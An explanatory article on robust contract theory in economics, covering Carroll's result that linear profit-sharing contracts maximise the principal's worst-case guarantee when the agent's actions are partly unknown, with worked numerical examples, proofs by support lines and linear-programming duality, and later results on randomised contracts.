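# Robust Contracts When the Principal Does Not Know What the Agent Can Do

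## What goes wrong when a contract is tuned to the actions the principal knows?

Contract theory, a branch of economics, studies how one party can use payments and rules to influence what another party does. In its basic model, a principal offers a contract to an agent, who does the work and bears its cost. The two might be an employer and a worker, a client and a lawyer, or a company's board and its chief executive. Most of the theory assumes that the principal cannot watch the agent but knows every action he could take. In robust contract theory, she knows only some of his options, suspects that he has others, and wants a contract that will leave her with something whatever those others turn out to be. Gabriel Carroll's *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (2015) sets up this problem in the form described below and proves that paying the agent a fixed share of output gives the principal the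 best such guarantee.

We can see why anyone would want such an assurance by looking at the contracts economists derive when they assume the principal's list is complete.

### Hidden actions

Carroll's *Robust Incentives for Effort* uses the example of a client who hires a consultant to solve a problem. The client can see whether the consultant solves it but not how hard he tries. Hard work makes success more likely, but the consultant may also succeed by luck without trying, or work hard and fail because the problem was too difficult. Economists call this moral hazard, or the hidden-action problem.

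In the model, the principal first offers a contract w(y), which sets the payment for each level of output y she might observe. The agent then chooses an action, which she does not see. Output is random, with probabilities that depend on the action. She pays him w(y) and keeps y − w(y). His payoff is w(y) − c, where c is the action's cost to him in money or effort.

An action is a pair (F, c), where F is a probability distribution over outputs and c is the agent's cost. It leaves out what the agent physically does, so two different activities count as the same action if they have the same F and c.

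Carroll's version also assumes that both parties are risk neutral, so they care only about their average payoff, and that the agent has limited liability, so the payment can never be negative.

In a small example, output can be 0, 4 or 8. If the agent works, these occur with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, an average of 4, and the work costs him 1. He can also do nothing, which costs nothing and produces nothing. Working therefore creates a surplus of 3 to divide.

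Without limited liability, the principal's ignorance would be harmless. She could demand 3 from the agent and let him keep all the output. His average payoff from working would be 4 − 1 − 3 = 0, just enough for him to accept, and she would get 3 whatever he then did. This arrangement is usually called "selling the firm to the agent" (Carroll 2021, *Contract Theory*, a textbook chapter). But when output is 0, the agent would have to pay the 3 out of his own money, and he may not have it. If payments to him cannot go below zero, the principal's income has to come out of the output, so it depends on what he does.

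### Why textbook contracts are finely tuned

The classical analysis gives the agent two options, high effort and low effort, and asks for the cheapest contract that makes him choose high. Bengt Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel lecture, gives the answer for a risk-averse agent, one who dislikes uncertain pay:

1/u′(w(y)) = λ + μ[1 − f_L(y)/f_H(y)]

Here f_H(y) and f_L(y) are the probabilities (or densities) of output y under high and low effort, and u′ is the value to the agent of a little more money, which falls as his pay rises. The constant λ has to be large enough for him to accept the contract, and the constant μ large enough for him to prefer high effort. Pay varies with output only through the fraction. The agent earns more when output has a higher likelihood ratio, f_H(y)/f_L(y), meaning that it is relatively more likely under high effort.

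The right-hand side does not include how much the output is worth to the principal. Holmström illustrates the consequence with burglary insurance. Suppose that locking the door makes a break-in less likely but does not affect how much the burglars take. Then the insured person should pay a fixed amount towards any break-in and the insurer should cover the rest, however large, because the size of the loss carries no information about whether the door was locked. By the same logic, pay can even fall as output rises, if a very good result points to lucky circumstances and a middling one points to effort.

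With a risk-neutral agent and limited liability, the contract becomes more extreme. Each unit of money promised at output y costs the principal f_H(y) on average when the agent works, and it raises the agent's expected pay from working, relative to slacking, by f_H(y) − f_L(y). The incentive per dollar of expected cost is greatest where the likelihood ratio f_H(y)/f_L(y) is highest, so she pays only at that output.

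In an example from Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen's *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026), the principal's reward can be 0, 1 or 7. Besides doing nothing, the agent can take a moderate action, which costs 1 and brings 1 or 7 with equal probability, or an intense one, which costs 2 and brings 7 with probability 5/6 and 1 with probability 1/6. The optimal contract pays 3 when the reward is 7 and nothing otherwise. The agent then takes the intense action, the reward averages 6, the payment averages 2.5, and the principal keeps 3.5. Paying the agent a fixed share of the reward would leave her at most 3, so the tuned contract is better if her information is right.

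That contract is better, but it leaves very little margin for error. The agent earns exactly 0.5 from either action, and he takes the intense one only because the model assumes he breaks ties in the principal's favor. Suppose the moderate action, which she does not intend him to take, really reached 7 with probability 0.52 instead of 0.50. He would then earn 0.56 from it and switch, and her profit would fall by more than a quarter, from 3.5 to 2.56.

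Holmström takes a more extreme example of this tuning from the economist James Mirrlees. Output is effort plus noise from a bell curve, so a disastrously low output is overwhelming evidence of slacking, even though it almost never happens. If there is no limit to how severe a punishment can be, the principal can pay a flat wage, severely punish outputs below some very low cutoff, and come as close as she likes to what she would earn if she could observe effort directly. Holmström calls the example "extremely unrealistic" and traces the result to the agent's limited options. In the model, the agent can only shift the average of the curve, while the principal can adjust pay at every point along it.

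Schemes of this type do badly when the agent has more actions to choose from. Holmström gives the example of a salesperson who earns a bonus for passing a monthly target and can see her running total. If she is far below the target near the end of the month, or already above it, she has a reason to push sales into the next month.

To write down the optimal contract, the principal also needs the exact probability of every output under every action, including actions she hopes the agent will avoid. Carroll (2018) notes in the survey *Robustness in Mechanism Design and Contracting* that actual pay-for-performance contracts do not contain likelihood ratios, and that a designer would struggle to apply the optimal-contract formula literally.

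### A bonus the agent can game

In the example with outputs 0, 4 and 8, suppose the principal believes the agent can only work or do nothing. Doing nothing always yields 0, so an output of 4 or 8 would prove that the agent worked. Paying a bonus only at 8 is therefore as good as any other way of paying him, and it would be the best way if the principal also had to deter half-hearted work that seldom yielded 8.

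The smallest such bonus is 4. It pays the agent 1 on average, which just covers his cost, and leaves the principal 3. We will compare a more generous bonus of 8 with a contract that gives him half of whatever he produces.

| Output | Chance if the agent works | Bonus contract pays | Half share pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 0 | 2 |
| 8 | 1/4 | 8 | 4 |

When the agent works, both contracts pay him 2 on average, which leaves him 1 after his cost and leaves the principal 2. If her list of his options is complete, she has no reason to prefer one contract to the other.

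Now suppose the agent can also take a gamble that the principal doesn't know about. It costs him nothing and yields 8 with probability slightly above 1/8, and 0 otherwise. Under the bonus contract, the gamble pays him slightly more than 8 × 1/8 = 1 on average, which is more than his payoff from working, so he takes it. Average output falls from 4 to about 1, and the principal earns nothing because she pays out the entire output as the bonus whenever the gamble succeeds. Under the half share, the gamble would pay the agent only about 0.5, so he keeps working and she still earns 2.

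The same damage occurs even when the chance of top output is not free. Suppose the extra option costs 0.9, almost as much as honest work, and reaches 8 with the same probability of 1/4 but otherwise yields 0. Under the bonus it leaves the agent 2 − 0.9 = 1.1, so he again abandons the work and the principal again ends up with nothing. Carroll's textbook chapter uses this case to warn about contracts that pay only for the highest output, since the agent may find a slightly less costly way to reach that output and neglect all the lower ones.

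A smaller bonus does not solve the problem either. With a bonus b between 4 and 8, the agent earns b/4 − 1 from working, so he prefers a free gamble once its chance of reaching 8 exceeds 1/4 − 1/b. The principal keeps 8 − b when the gamble succeeds, so at that threshold the expected profit is about 3 − b/4 − 8/b. This is largest when b is roughly 5.66, where it is only about 0.17, and it is zero when b is 4 or 8. The contract fails because it pays nothing for an output of 4, which gives the agent no reason to prefer an action that often produces 4 over one that never does.

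### The guarantee

To compare contracts in general, the principal needs a way to score them that accounts for actions she may not know about. The agent's technology, A, is the set of all actions available to him. He knows A, but she knows only a subset of it, the known technology A₀, and thinks A could be any set of actions that contains A₀. In the example, A₀ contains two actions, working and doing nothing.

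For any contract w and any technology A, one can work out which action the agent would choose and hence the principal's expected profit; write this as V(w | A). If he is indifferent between several actions, the model has him choose the one she likes best. The guarantee of the contract is then

V(w) = inf V(w | A), taken over all A ⊇ A₀,

that is, the lowest expected profit that any technology containing the known one could leave her with. (A technology must also satisfy a mild mathematical condition, which ensures that the agent has a best choice.) It may help to imagine an opponent, whom economists call Nature, who sees the contract and then picks the technology that is worst for the principal. The max-min rule tells her to choose the contract whose guarantee is highest. Whether a reasonable person should plan for the worst in this way is a matter of dispute.

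The bonus of 8 guarantees the principal exactly zero. She cannot lose money, because the bonus never exceeds the output, but with the free gamble she may make none.

The half share has a guarantee of 1. The agent can secure a payoff of 1 by working, so he will never take an action that pays him less than 1 on average, and under this contract the principal always receives as much as she pays him. Her profit falls almost to 1 if the agent also has a free action that yields 4 with probability slightly above 1/2, and 0 otherwise. He then earns slightly more than 1 by taking the new action, which leaves her slightly more than 1 instead of 2. At a probability of exactly 1/2 he would be indifferent and would keep working, so her profit can get arbitrarily close to 1 but never reach it. This is why the definition uses an infimum, the greatest lower bound, rather than a minimum.

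So the half share is not immune to unforeseen actions either. What it does is limit the loss.

Carroll shows that, in the basic model, a contract's guarantee is the same whether the principal allows for every superset of A₀ or only for A₀ itself and A₀ with one more action. This one action must be allowed to be anything. If the principal could limit it to actions resembling the known ones, the results would change.

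The principal still knows which outputs are possible, with 0 as the lowest, and she observes output correctly. She knows the cost and the probabilities of each action in A₀, and at least one of those actions produces more on average than it costs. She also knows that no action has a negative cost to the agent. This excludes actions that benefit him in themselves, and Carroll accepts that the model does not suit cases where such private benefits could be very large, as when the agent might steal all the output. Most importantly, she knows that the agent picks whichever action gives him the highest expected payoff.

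Carroll's principal has no prior, meaning that she assigns no probabilities to the technologies the agent might have. With a prior, she could choose the contract with the highest average profit, but that contract would in general depend on the prior, much as the textbook contract depends on the likelihood ratios. Yet each action has definite odds of producing each outcome, and both parties agree on them. This mixture is slightly odd. Carroll defends it by suggesting that the risk in a given action comes from fairly familiar physical events, whereas whole technologies are too abstract to assign odds to. He concedes that decision theorists' axioms for worst-case reasoning would not by themselves explain why the model treats the two kinds of uncertainty differently.

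Let U₀(w) be the agent's highest expected payoff, net of cost, from the known actions under contract w. In the example, U₀ is 1 for both the bonus of 8 and the half share. Unknown actions only add to the agent's choices, so whichever action he chooses, his expected payoff must be at least U₀(w). Since no action has a negative cost, the principal's average payment must also be at least U₀(w). This is all she can infer, and it guarantees her a profit only under the half share, where she keeps as much as she pays and so earns at least 1 on average. Under the bonus, she could pay an average of 1 and earn nothing.

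## Why does paying a fixed share of output give the best guarantee?

The principal must pay the agent at least U₀(w) on average. This lower bound gives her a guarantee only if the contract ensures that she earns a lot whenever she pays him a lot. A fixed share of output does this at every level of output. If the agent gets a share α, she keeps (1 − α)/α for each unit she pays him.

### What a given share guarantees

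Suppose the principal offers w(y) = αy, with α above 0, and the agent chooses an action with cost c, known or unknown. As before, it must leave him at least what the known actions would:

E[αy] − c ≥ U₀(α)

Here E is the average under the action he chooses, and U₀(α) is short for U₀ of the linear contract with share α. Since c is never negative, his average pay E[αy] is also at least U₀(α). She keeps (1 − α)/α for each unit of that pay, so her average profit is at least

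((1 − α)/α) · U₀(α).

Carroll notes that the economist Sylvain Chassang had published the same calculation in 2013.

A principal who pays a fixed share of output needs very little information to guarantee herself a payoff. *A General Framework for Robust Contracting Models* (Walton and Carroll, 2022) gives the example of a principal who pays the agent a quarter of output and knows that some action would leave him at least 1,500. He will therefore choose an action that pays him at least that much. She keeps three times what she pays, so she gets at least 4,500, without knowing anything about his other actions.

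No linear contract guarantees more than this bound. The agent could always have a free action, unknown to the principal, whose average output is slightly above U₀(α)/α. This action pays him slightly more than U₀(α), so he takes it, and the principal gets only slightly more than the bound.

### Choosing the share

Giving the agent a larger share has two opposite effects on the guarantee. He earns more from the known work, so an unknown action has to produce more before he will switch to it. But the principal keeps less of the output. In the example, the known work yields 4 on average and costs 1, which gives the following numbers.

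| Share α | Agent's payoff from working, U₀ | Least average output that can tempt him away | Principal's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 2.33 | 0.93 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 2.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

To find the best share in general, take a known action with average output E[y] and cost c, and put U₀ = αE[y] − c into the formula. The guarantee becomes

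E[y] + c − αE[y] − c/α.

Only the last two terms depend on α. Their product is always cE[y], so their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at α = √(c/E[y]). The guarantee is then E[y] + c − 2√(cE[y]), or

(√E[y] − √c)².

In the running example, the share is √(1/4) = 1/2 and the guarantee is (2 − 1)² = 1, as in the table. In *Robust Incentives for Effort*, Carroll illustrates the guarantee with an action that yields 90 at a cost of 10, and a share of 1/3. The agent can earn 20 after his cost, so the principal is guaranteed 40. The formula also gives 1/3 as the best share.

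When the principal knows of several actions, she calculates √E[y] − √c for each and sets the share that is best for the action with the highest value. That action may not create the most surplus. Suppose that in our example she also knows of an action that yields 7 on average and costs 3.5. Its surplus is 3.5, against 3 for the ordinary work, but √7 − √3.5 is only about 0.77, against 1. She therefore keeps the half share, under which the more productive action would earn the agent nothing after his costs. Her guarantee depends on how much he can earn from an action she knows about, and a high-cost action leaves him little unless his share is large.

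The probabilities of individual outputs affect the share only through the average output. Any known action that averages 4 and costs 1 leads to the same half share, whether it yields 4 every time or 8 half the time and 0 otherwise.

### Why no other contract does better

So far we have only compared linear contracts with each other. Carroll's Theorem 1 shows that among all contracts that never pay less than zero, including bonuses, caps and more elaborate schedules, some linear contract has the highest guarantee. To prove this, he starts with any contract that has a positive guarantee and constructs a linear one whose guarantee is at least as high.

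We can illustrate the construction with a contract that pays 6 when output is 8 and nothing otherwise. The agent earns 6/4 − 1 = 1/2 from the known work, and the calculation for bonuses in the previous section gives a guarantee of 1/6.

On a graph with output on the horizontal axis and payment on the vertical axis, the contract consists of the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (8, 6). Each action has an average output and an average payment, so it is also a point on the graph. That point is an average of the contract's three points, so it lies in the triangle with those corners, which is called the convex hull of the contract's graph. Since Nature can invent any distribution of output, every point of the triangle also corresponds to a possible action.

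The agent never accepts average pay below 1/2, so we can ignore the part of the triangle below that height. The principal's profit is output minus payment, so for a given payment Nature wants to be as far to the left as possible. The worst point for the principal is therefore where the triangle's left edge, which runs from (0, 0) to (8, 6), reaches height 1/2. There, average output is 2/3 and average pay is 1/2, so her profit is 1/6. This point corresponds to a free gamble that yields 8 with probability 1/12 and otherwise nothing. Nature raises that probability very slightly so that the agent prefers the gamble to working.

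For any contract with a positive guarantee, the agent's expected pay under the worst-case output distribution is exactly U₀(w). If it were higher, Nature could mix in a small chance of zero output. This would lower the principal's expected profit, since she earns nothing or loses money when output is zero.

Next, we draw a support line, which touches the region at the worst point and has the whole region on one side. In the example, it runs along the left edge of the triangle, where payment equals 3/4 of output. The line lies on or above the original contract at every output, so it never requires a negative payment. We can therefore treat it as a contract that pays the agent a 3/4 share of output.

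The new contract pays the agent 3 when output is 4, where the bonus paid nothing. Honest work yields 4 half the time, so his payoff from it rises from 1/2 to 2. For each unit she pays, the principal now keeps exactly 1/3 of a unit at every output level, which is what she kept at the worst point of the old contract. Her guarantee therefore rises from 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 to 1/3 × 2 = 2/3. Lowering the agent's share from 3/4 to 1/2, the best share, raises it to 1.

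In general, the support line gives two numbers, κ and λ, with λ above zero, such that

y − w(y) ≥ κ + λw(y) for every output y, and V(w) = κ + λU₀(w).

The inequality puts a floor under the principal's profit that rises with the agent's pay, and the equation states that her guarantee is that floor, evaluated at the least he would accept. The new contract is the one that turns the inequality into an equality:

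w′(y) = (y − κ)/(1 + λ).

Since w′ pays at least as much as w at every output, U₀(w′) is at least U₀(w). So

V(w′) ≥ κ + λU₀(w′) ≥ κ + λU₀(w) = V(w).

Any contract with a positive guarantee gets it from a linear inequality of this kind. A nonlinear contract satisfies the inequality with slack at some outputs, which does not help the principal in the worst case. She could use that slack to raise the agent's pay from honest work, which would raise her guarantee.

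The support line may cross the vertical axis at some β above zero. The new contract is then affine and pays the agent β even when he produces nothing. Removing β saves the principal that amount and doesn't change which action the agent prefers, because he would have received β whatever he did. For instance, a half share plus a flat wage of 0.3 guarantees her 0.7, while the half share alone guarantees her 1. Without β, the contract is linear. A best linear contract exists because the guarantee varies continuously with the share between 0 and 1.

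### The same proof as a linear program

Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts*, reach the same result with linear programming, a standard method for minimising or maximising a weighted sum subject to linear constraints. They number the possible outputs y₁ to yₙ and let Nature choose a probability πᵢ for each output, along with a cost c, so as to

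minimise Σ πᵢ(yᵢ − wᵢ), subject to Σ πᵢwᵢ − c ≥ U₀(w) and Σ πᵢ = 1,

with no negative probabilities or costs. The sum in the objective is the principal's profit, and the constraint involving U₀(w) ensures that the agent is willing to choose Nature's action.

Every linear program has a partner, called its dual, in which each constraint of the original becomes a variable. Here the dual asks for a number κ and a non-negative number λ that

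maximise λU₀(w) + κ, subject to λwᵢ + κ ≤ yᵢ − wᵢ for every output.

The strong duality theorem implies that the two problems have the same optimal value, which is the guarantee. For the bonus of 6, the constraints are κ ≤ 0 at output 0, κ ≤ 4 at output 4 and 6λ + κ ≤ 2 at output 8. The best choice is κ = 0 and λ = 1/3, which gives a value of 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, as before. Here λ is the amount by which the principal's guarantee rises when the known actions assure the agent one more unit.

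Raising each payment until its constraint holds with equality gives a payment of (yᵢ − κ)/(1 + λ). The old values of κ and λ still satisfy every constraint, and U₀ has not fallen, so the guarantee is at least as high. Removing the constant then leaves a linear contract. In the example, only the payment at output 4 changes, from 0 to 3.

This is the geometric argument in different notation. Rearranged, the dual constraint for an output requires the contract's point at that output to lie on or below the line (y − κ)/(1 + λ). Solving the dual therefore means searching the lines that lie on or above the contract for the one that gives the best bound on profit, which is the line that touches the region at Nature's worst point. Carroll shows that such a line exists using the separating hyperplane theorem, which implies that a flat boundary can divide any two convex regions that do not overlap.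 Kambhampati and colleagues use strong duality instead, and since the two theorems are equivalent, they remark that the proofs are the same at a deeper level. Their proof is shorter, although its simplest form requires a finite list of outputs.

Carroll also gives an argument, suggested by Lucas Maestri, that uses neither theorem. Honest work produces 4 on average, of which the bonus of 6 pays the agent 1.5. A flat share of 1.5/4 = 3/8 pays him the same average, so he still earns 1/2 from working. Some unknown action might tempt him away under the share and lower average output. But then, under the bonus, Nature could have offered him a diluted version of honest work at the same cost as the tempting action. The diluted version has the same results as honest work with some probability and otherwise yields nothing, and Nature can set that probability so that average output matches the tempting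 action's. The agent would take it, and the principal would earn no more than she earns under the share. So the bonus cannot have the higher guarantee. The 3/8 share guarantees her 5/6.

Carroll prefers the support line because it still works when the principal observes more than output. It also makes it clearer when nonlinear contracts are strictly worse.

### When only a linear contract will do

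Theorem 1 allows other contracts to match the guarantee of the best fixed share. Suppose the known work yields 4 with certainty, still at a cost of 1. The half share guarantees 1, as before. So does a contract that pays 2 for an output of either 4 or 8. The cap on pay does not change the guarantee, because the known work never yields 8 and the worst case need not include that output.

Ties like this disappear when the known actions have full support, which means that every known action except doing nothing has some chance of producing every possible output. Carroll proves that all of the best contracts are then linear. The argument again uses the new contract w′, which pays at least as much as w at every output. If w′ pays strictly more at even one output, the agent's payoff from his known work strictly rises, because that work sometimes produces that output. The guarantee includes λ times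 this payoff, and λ is positive, so the guarantee also strictly rises and w cannot have been a best contract.

The running example has full support, since the known work can yield 0, 4 or 8, and the half share is its only best contract. With more known actions, two different shares could still tie for best. If the principal also knew of an action that yields 6.25 on average and costs 2.25, then √E[y] − √c would be 1 for both actions, and shares of 0.5 and 0.6 would each guarantee her 1.

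### What the agent can afford to lose

The result depends most on the assumption of limited liability. Without it, the principal in the example could sell the firm to the agent for 3. No contract could guarantee her more, because the agent may have only the known actions, the best of which creates a surplus of 3. Her best guarantee falls from 3 to 1 when the agent has no money to put at risk.

The agent's other job offers impose a different constraint from his lack of money. Suppose he could earn 1.5 elsewhere, so the principal must assure him an average payoff of at least that much. The half share gives him only 1. She could add a flat wage of 0.5, which would cut her guarantee to 0.5. Or she could raise his share to 5/8, which also brings his payoff up to 1.5 but guarantees her 0.9. The larger share is better for her because the extra pay also rewards output. Carroll's Theorem 3 shows that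 raising the share always works. Under a requirement of this kind, which economists call a participation constraint, there is still a best contract that is linear.

Carroll adds that the floor of zero on payments is only a convention. If the lowest possible payment is some other number, positive or negative, and there is no participation constraint, a best contract pays that number plus a share of output. To combine this with the participation result, suppose the agent in the example has enough savings to pay a fee up front, and will accept any contract that leaves him with at least zero on average.

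| Largest fee the agent can pay | Share of output he receives | Principal's guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 2.67 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |

A fee of 1 takes everything the agent would have gained from the half share. To charge more, the principal has to raise his share to keep him willing, and at a fee of 3 he owns all the output, so she has sold him the firm. Walton and Carroll concede that limited liability may be a less natural assumption in contracts between firms than in contracts with individuals. The theory therefore implies that the principal should sell the firm to an agent who has enough capital.

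### Ties, and the range of unknown actions

The model assumes that the agent breaks ties in the principal's favour, which seems out of place in a worst-case theory. Carroll defends this by interpreting a contract as a payment rule plus a recommended action, which the agent follows when he has no reason not to. Kambhampati and colleagues assume instead that he breaks ties against the principal, and find that every linear contract with a positive share keeps the same guarantee.

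The two assumptions about how the agent breaks ties give different results only when the principal pays nothing. Suppose she also knows of a free action that yields 5/4 on average. Its value of √E[y] − √c is about 1.12, higher than the 1 for ordinary work, so the formula gives a share of zero. The agent is then indifferent between the free action and idleness. If he breaks ties in her favour, he takes the free action and she is guaranteed 5/4, but if he breaks them against her, she is guaranteed nothing. Even then, she can get as close to 5/4 as she likes by paying a small enough positive share, because any positive share makes him strictly prefer the free action to idleness.

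Risk neutrality is easier to relax. Carroll reports that if both parties instead maximise the average value of some known utility function of money, a variation of the same proof yields a contract that is affine in utilities.

The result depends heavily on Nature's freedom to choose the agent's unknown actions. The proof needs the worst point to lie on the edge of the convex hull, where a line can touch the region without cutting through it. If the principal could rule out enough actions, the worst remaining point might lie inside the region, and no such line would exist. Walton and Carroll explain that the best contract may be nonlinear and closely fitted to the possible actions when there are few of them, but that an agent with a rich range of actions can exploit any such nonlinearity. Linear contracts still give the best guarantee under some restrictions on the unknown actions, such as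 a known minimum cost for producing a given average output.

### What the theorem does not justify

Economists who build applied models often assume that the principal knows everything the agent can do, and restrict her to linear contracts because these are easy to work with. Carroll warns that his theorem does not support this practice, because the best linear contract for a known technology generally differs from the one with the best guarantee.

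In the running example, the best share is 1/4 if the known list is complete. It pays the agent 1 on average, which just covers his cost, and leaves the principal 3, while the half share would leave her only 2. But the quarter share has a guarantee of zero. Because the agent gains nothing from working, he would switch to any free action with even a slight chance of producing something.

When the principal does know the technology, linear contracts can also be much worse than the alternatives. Dütting and colleagues report a theorem that if the agent has n actions, the best linear contract always earns the principal at least 1/n of the profit from the best contract of any kind. For some technologies, it earns hardly more than that.

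## Can the principal do better by choosing the contract at random?

The half share guarantees the principal only 1 because Nature can fit the technology to it, by adding a free action that yields just over 2 on average. Against a share of 0.4, a free action that yields just over 1.5 would leave her with less than this one would. If the principal instead draws the share at random, and Nature has to fix the technology before the draw, Nature needs one technology that does well against every share she might draw.

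The agent sees the result of the draw before he chooses an action. If he had to act first, randomizing would not help the principal, because the agent is risk neutral and would treat the lottery as a single contract that pays the average of the possible payments at each output.

### A coin toss between two shares

Suppose the principal tosses a coin and offers the agent a 1/2 share of output on heads and a 0.4 share on tails. On their own, these shares guarantee her 1 and 0.9. In the worst case for the 1/2 share, the agent takes a free action that yields 2, and in the worst case for the 0.4 share, he takes one that yields 1.5 (ignoring the tiny amounts needed to break ties). But the agent has the same list of actions after either result. If both free actions are on it, he takes the one that yields 2 whichever share he holds. The principal then keeps 1 after heads and 1.2 after tails, an average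 of 1.1.

Nature does better without attaching a cost to the more productive action, even though a cost could keep the agent from choosing it after tails. At a cost of 0.1, that action would have to yield 2.2 for the agent to choose it after heads, and a costless alternative would have to yield 1.95 for him to choose it after tails. The principal would then earn 1.135 on average, which is more than without the cost.

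The example illustrates a general result in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem* (Kambhampati, 2022). Whenever the best single contract gives the agent a positive share, a fair coin toss between that share and a slightly smaller one guarantees the principal strictly more. Worst-case output stays the same, and half the time the principal pays less for it.

The second share must not be too small. In the example, a coin toss between 1/2 and 0.3 guarantees 1.2, but one between 1/2 and 1/4 guarantees only 1. Against the second lottery, Nature adds a free action that produces almost nothing. The agent takes it when his share is 1/4, because working would earn him nothing after costs, and works when his share is 1/2. The principal then earns 2 half the time and almost nothing otherwise.

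Kambhampati traces the idea to a remark by Carroll, who noticed that the single-contract problem has no saddle point. A saddle point is a pair of choices, here a contract and a technology, each of which is the best reply to the other. In finite games where one player's gain is the other's loss, such a pair always exists once the players may randomise, so the lack of one with a single contract suggested that a lottery would help. The standard theorems do not cover this case, because Nature chooses sets of actions and there is no obvious way to average two sets that meets the theorems' conditions. Kambhampati therefore builds the improving lottery directly.

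He also shows that the improvement depends on limited liability but not on the agent being risk-neutral. If the agent only had to break even on average, the principal could sell him the firm for 3, and no lottery could do better.

### Straightening every contract in the lottery

Kambhampati's result left open what the best lottery looks like. Kambhampati and colleagues (2025) show that for any lottery over finitely many contracts, there is a lottery over at most as many linear contracts with a guarantee at least as high. This preserves the case for sharing output, because the principal does not need to include bonuses, caps or other irregular contracts in such a lottery.

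Their proof extends the linear program for a single contract. If the lottery offers contract wₜ with probability pₜ, Nature designs one action for each contract, with output probabilities πₜ and cost cₜ, so as to minimise the principal's average profit. Each action has to satisfy two kinds of constraint:

- the agent who draws wₜ must earn at least U₀(wₜ) from the action designed for him;
- he must not prefer an action that Nature designed for some other contract, since all of these actions are on his list.

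Economists call this a screening problem. In the usual example, a seller designs several versions of a product so that each type of customer will choose the one meant for them. Here the designer is Nature, and the agent's type is the contract he drew at random.

The second constraint complicates the argument. With a single contract, the dual program gave a line on or above the contract, and raising every payment to that line could only help the principal. With several contracts, the line for one contract also depends on any other contract under which the agent is on the verge of taking the first contract's action. If that other contract is nonlinear, the result may not be a straight line.

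Kambhampati and colleagues avoid this problem by showing that these dependencies need never form a loop. Suppose that agents holding two equally likely contracts each slightly preferred the other's action, which the proof allows by loosening the constraints a little. Nature could then swap the two actions. Total output would stay the same, but the agent would earn more and the principal less, so Nature's original choice could not have been the worst for the principal. The general proof applies the same reasoning to longer loops and unequal probabilities.

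Without loops, any lottery that contains nonlinear contracts has at least one nonlinear contract whose line depends only on contracts that are already linear. The principal can straighten that contract, remove any constant payment, and repeat until every contract is linear, without changing the probabilities. How to pay the agent is therefore a separate problem from how to hedge against Nature, and the best way to pay the agent is still a share of output.

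### The best lottery over shares

Under a linear contract, only the average output of an action matters. Let e(α) be the average output of the action the agent takes if he draws the share α. A slightly larger share raises his payoff at the rate e(α), because he receives that much more of what he produces. At a share of zero he can earn nothing, so his payoff at any share α is at most the area under the curve e between 0 and α. It must also be at least what the known actions would give him:

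∫₀^α e(t) dt ≥ U₀(α) for every share α.

Nature can choose any curve that satisfies this inequality, never falls as the share rises, and stays within the possible outputs. The principal's profit at share α is (1 − α)e(α), and she wants to draw shares with probabilities that leave Nature as little room as possible. She can do this by making the probability density proportional to 1/(1 − α) on an interval from 0 to some upper limit α\*. The factor 1 − α then cancels, and her average profit depends only on the area under the curve up to α\*:

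average profit = ∫₀^α\* e(t) dt / (−ln(1 − α\*)) ≥ U₀(α\*) / (−ln(1 − α\*)).

The divisor −ln(1 − α\*) makes the probabilities add up to one. The chance of drawing a share no larger than α is ln(1 − α)/ln(1 − α\*). What remains is to choose the upper limit, and the best guarantee from any lottery is

max over α of U₀(α)/(−ln(1 − α)),

which the principal obtains by setting α\* at the maximising share.

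In the running example, U₀(α) is 4α − 1 for shares above 1/4. The guarantee is highest at α\* ≈ 0.618, where it is about 1.53, compared with 1 for the half share. The principal draws a share above 1/2 about 28% of the time. About 30% of the time she draws a share below 1/4, at which the agent's pay for honest work would not cover the agent's cost. The average share is about 0.36.

The lottery raises the guarantee by about half, but it earns the principal less than the half share if her list of the agent's actions is complete. In that case the half share earns her 2 and the lottery earns 1.53 on average, because the agent does nothing when his share is too small. If the agent also has the free action that yields just over 2, the half share earns her 1 and the lottery still earns 1.53. The lottery earns the same in both cases because her profit under it is determined by the agent's best payoff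 at the share α\*, which comes from a known productive action either way.

No contract, random or not, guarantees the principal more than 1.53. To prove this, Kambhampati and colleagues construct one technology under which no contract, linear or not, earns the principal more. In the example, this technology contains a free action that yields 1.53, honest work, and a continuous range of actions between them, whose costs rise slowly at first and then more steeply. An output of 2 costs the agent about 0.06 and an output of 3 about 0.44. These costs lead an agent with share α to choose an output of 1.53/(1 − α), so the principal keeps 1.53 at every share up to α\*.

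A nonlinear contract does no better, because the agent can also water down any of these actions, accepting some chance of producing nothing in return for a lower cost. Suppose a contract leads him to choose the output that an agent with share α would have chosen. Watering the action down slightly would save him α for each unit of output lost. Since he doesn't do this, the contract must pay him at least a share α of his output on average, which leaves the principal at most 1.53. The lottery and this technology form the saddle point that the single-contract problem lacks. Because of this technology, offering the agent a menu of contracts cannot raise the guarantee either.

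In practice, a lottery has finitely many outcomes. In an earlier version of the paper, Kambhampati and colleagues work out the best lottery over evenly spaced shares. With shares of 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1 available, the principal should draw 1/4 with probability 0.4 and 1/2 with probability 0.6. This guarantees her 1.2, whereas a fair coin toss between the same two shares guarantees only 1. Steps of 0.1 raise the guarantee to about 1.41 and steps of 0.01 to about 1.52. No finite grid reaches the full 1.53, but the principal loses little by using a fairly coarse one.

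### How much the lottery is worth

The advantage of choosing at random over offering a single contract grows as the known work becomes less profitable. The figures below keep that work's average output at 4 and vary its cost.

| Cost of honest work | Best guarantee from one share | Best guarantee from a lottery | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.53 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.75 | 2.2 |
| 3.6 | 0.011 | 0.082 | 7.8 |
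| 3.96 | 0.0001 | 0.0052 | 52 |

Kambhampati and colleagues prove that the ratio has no upper limit as the cost approaches the output. But the sums involved also shrink towards zero, so the largest ratios occur when almost no money is at stake.

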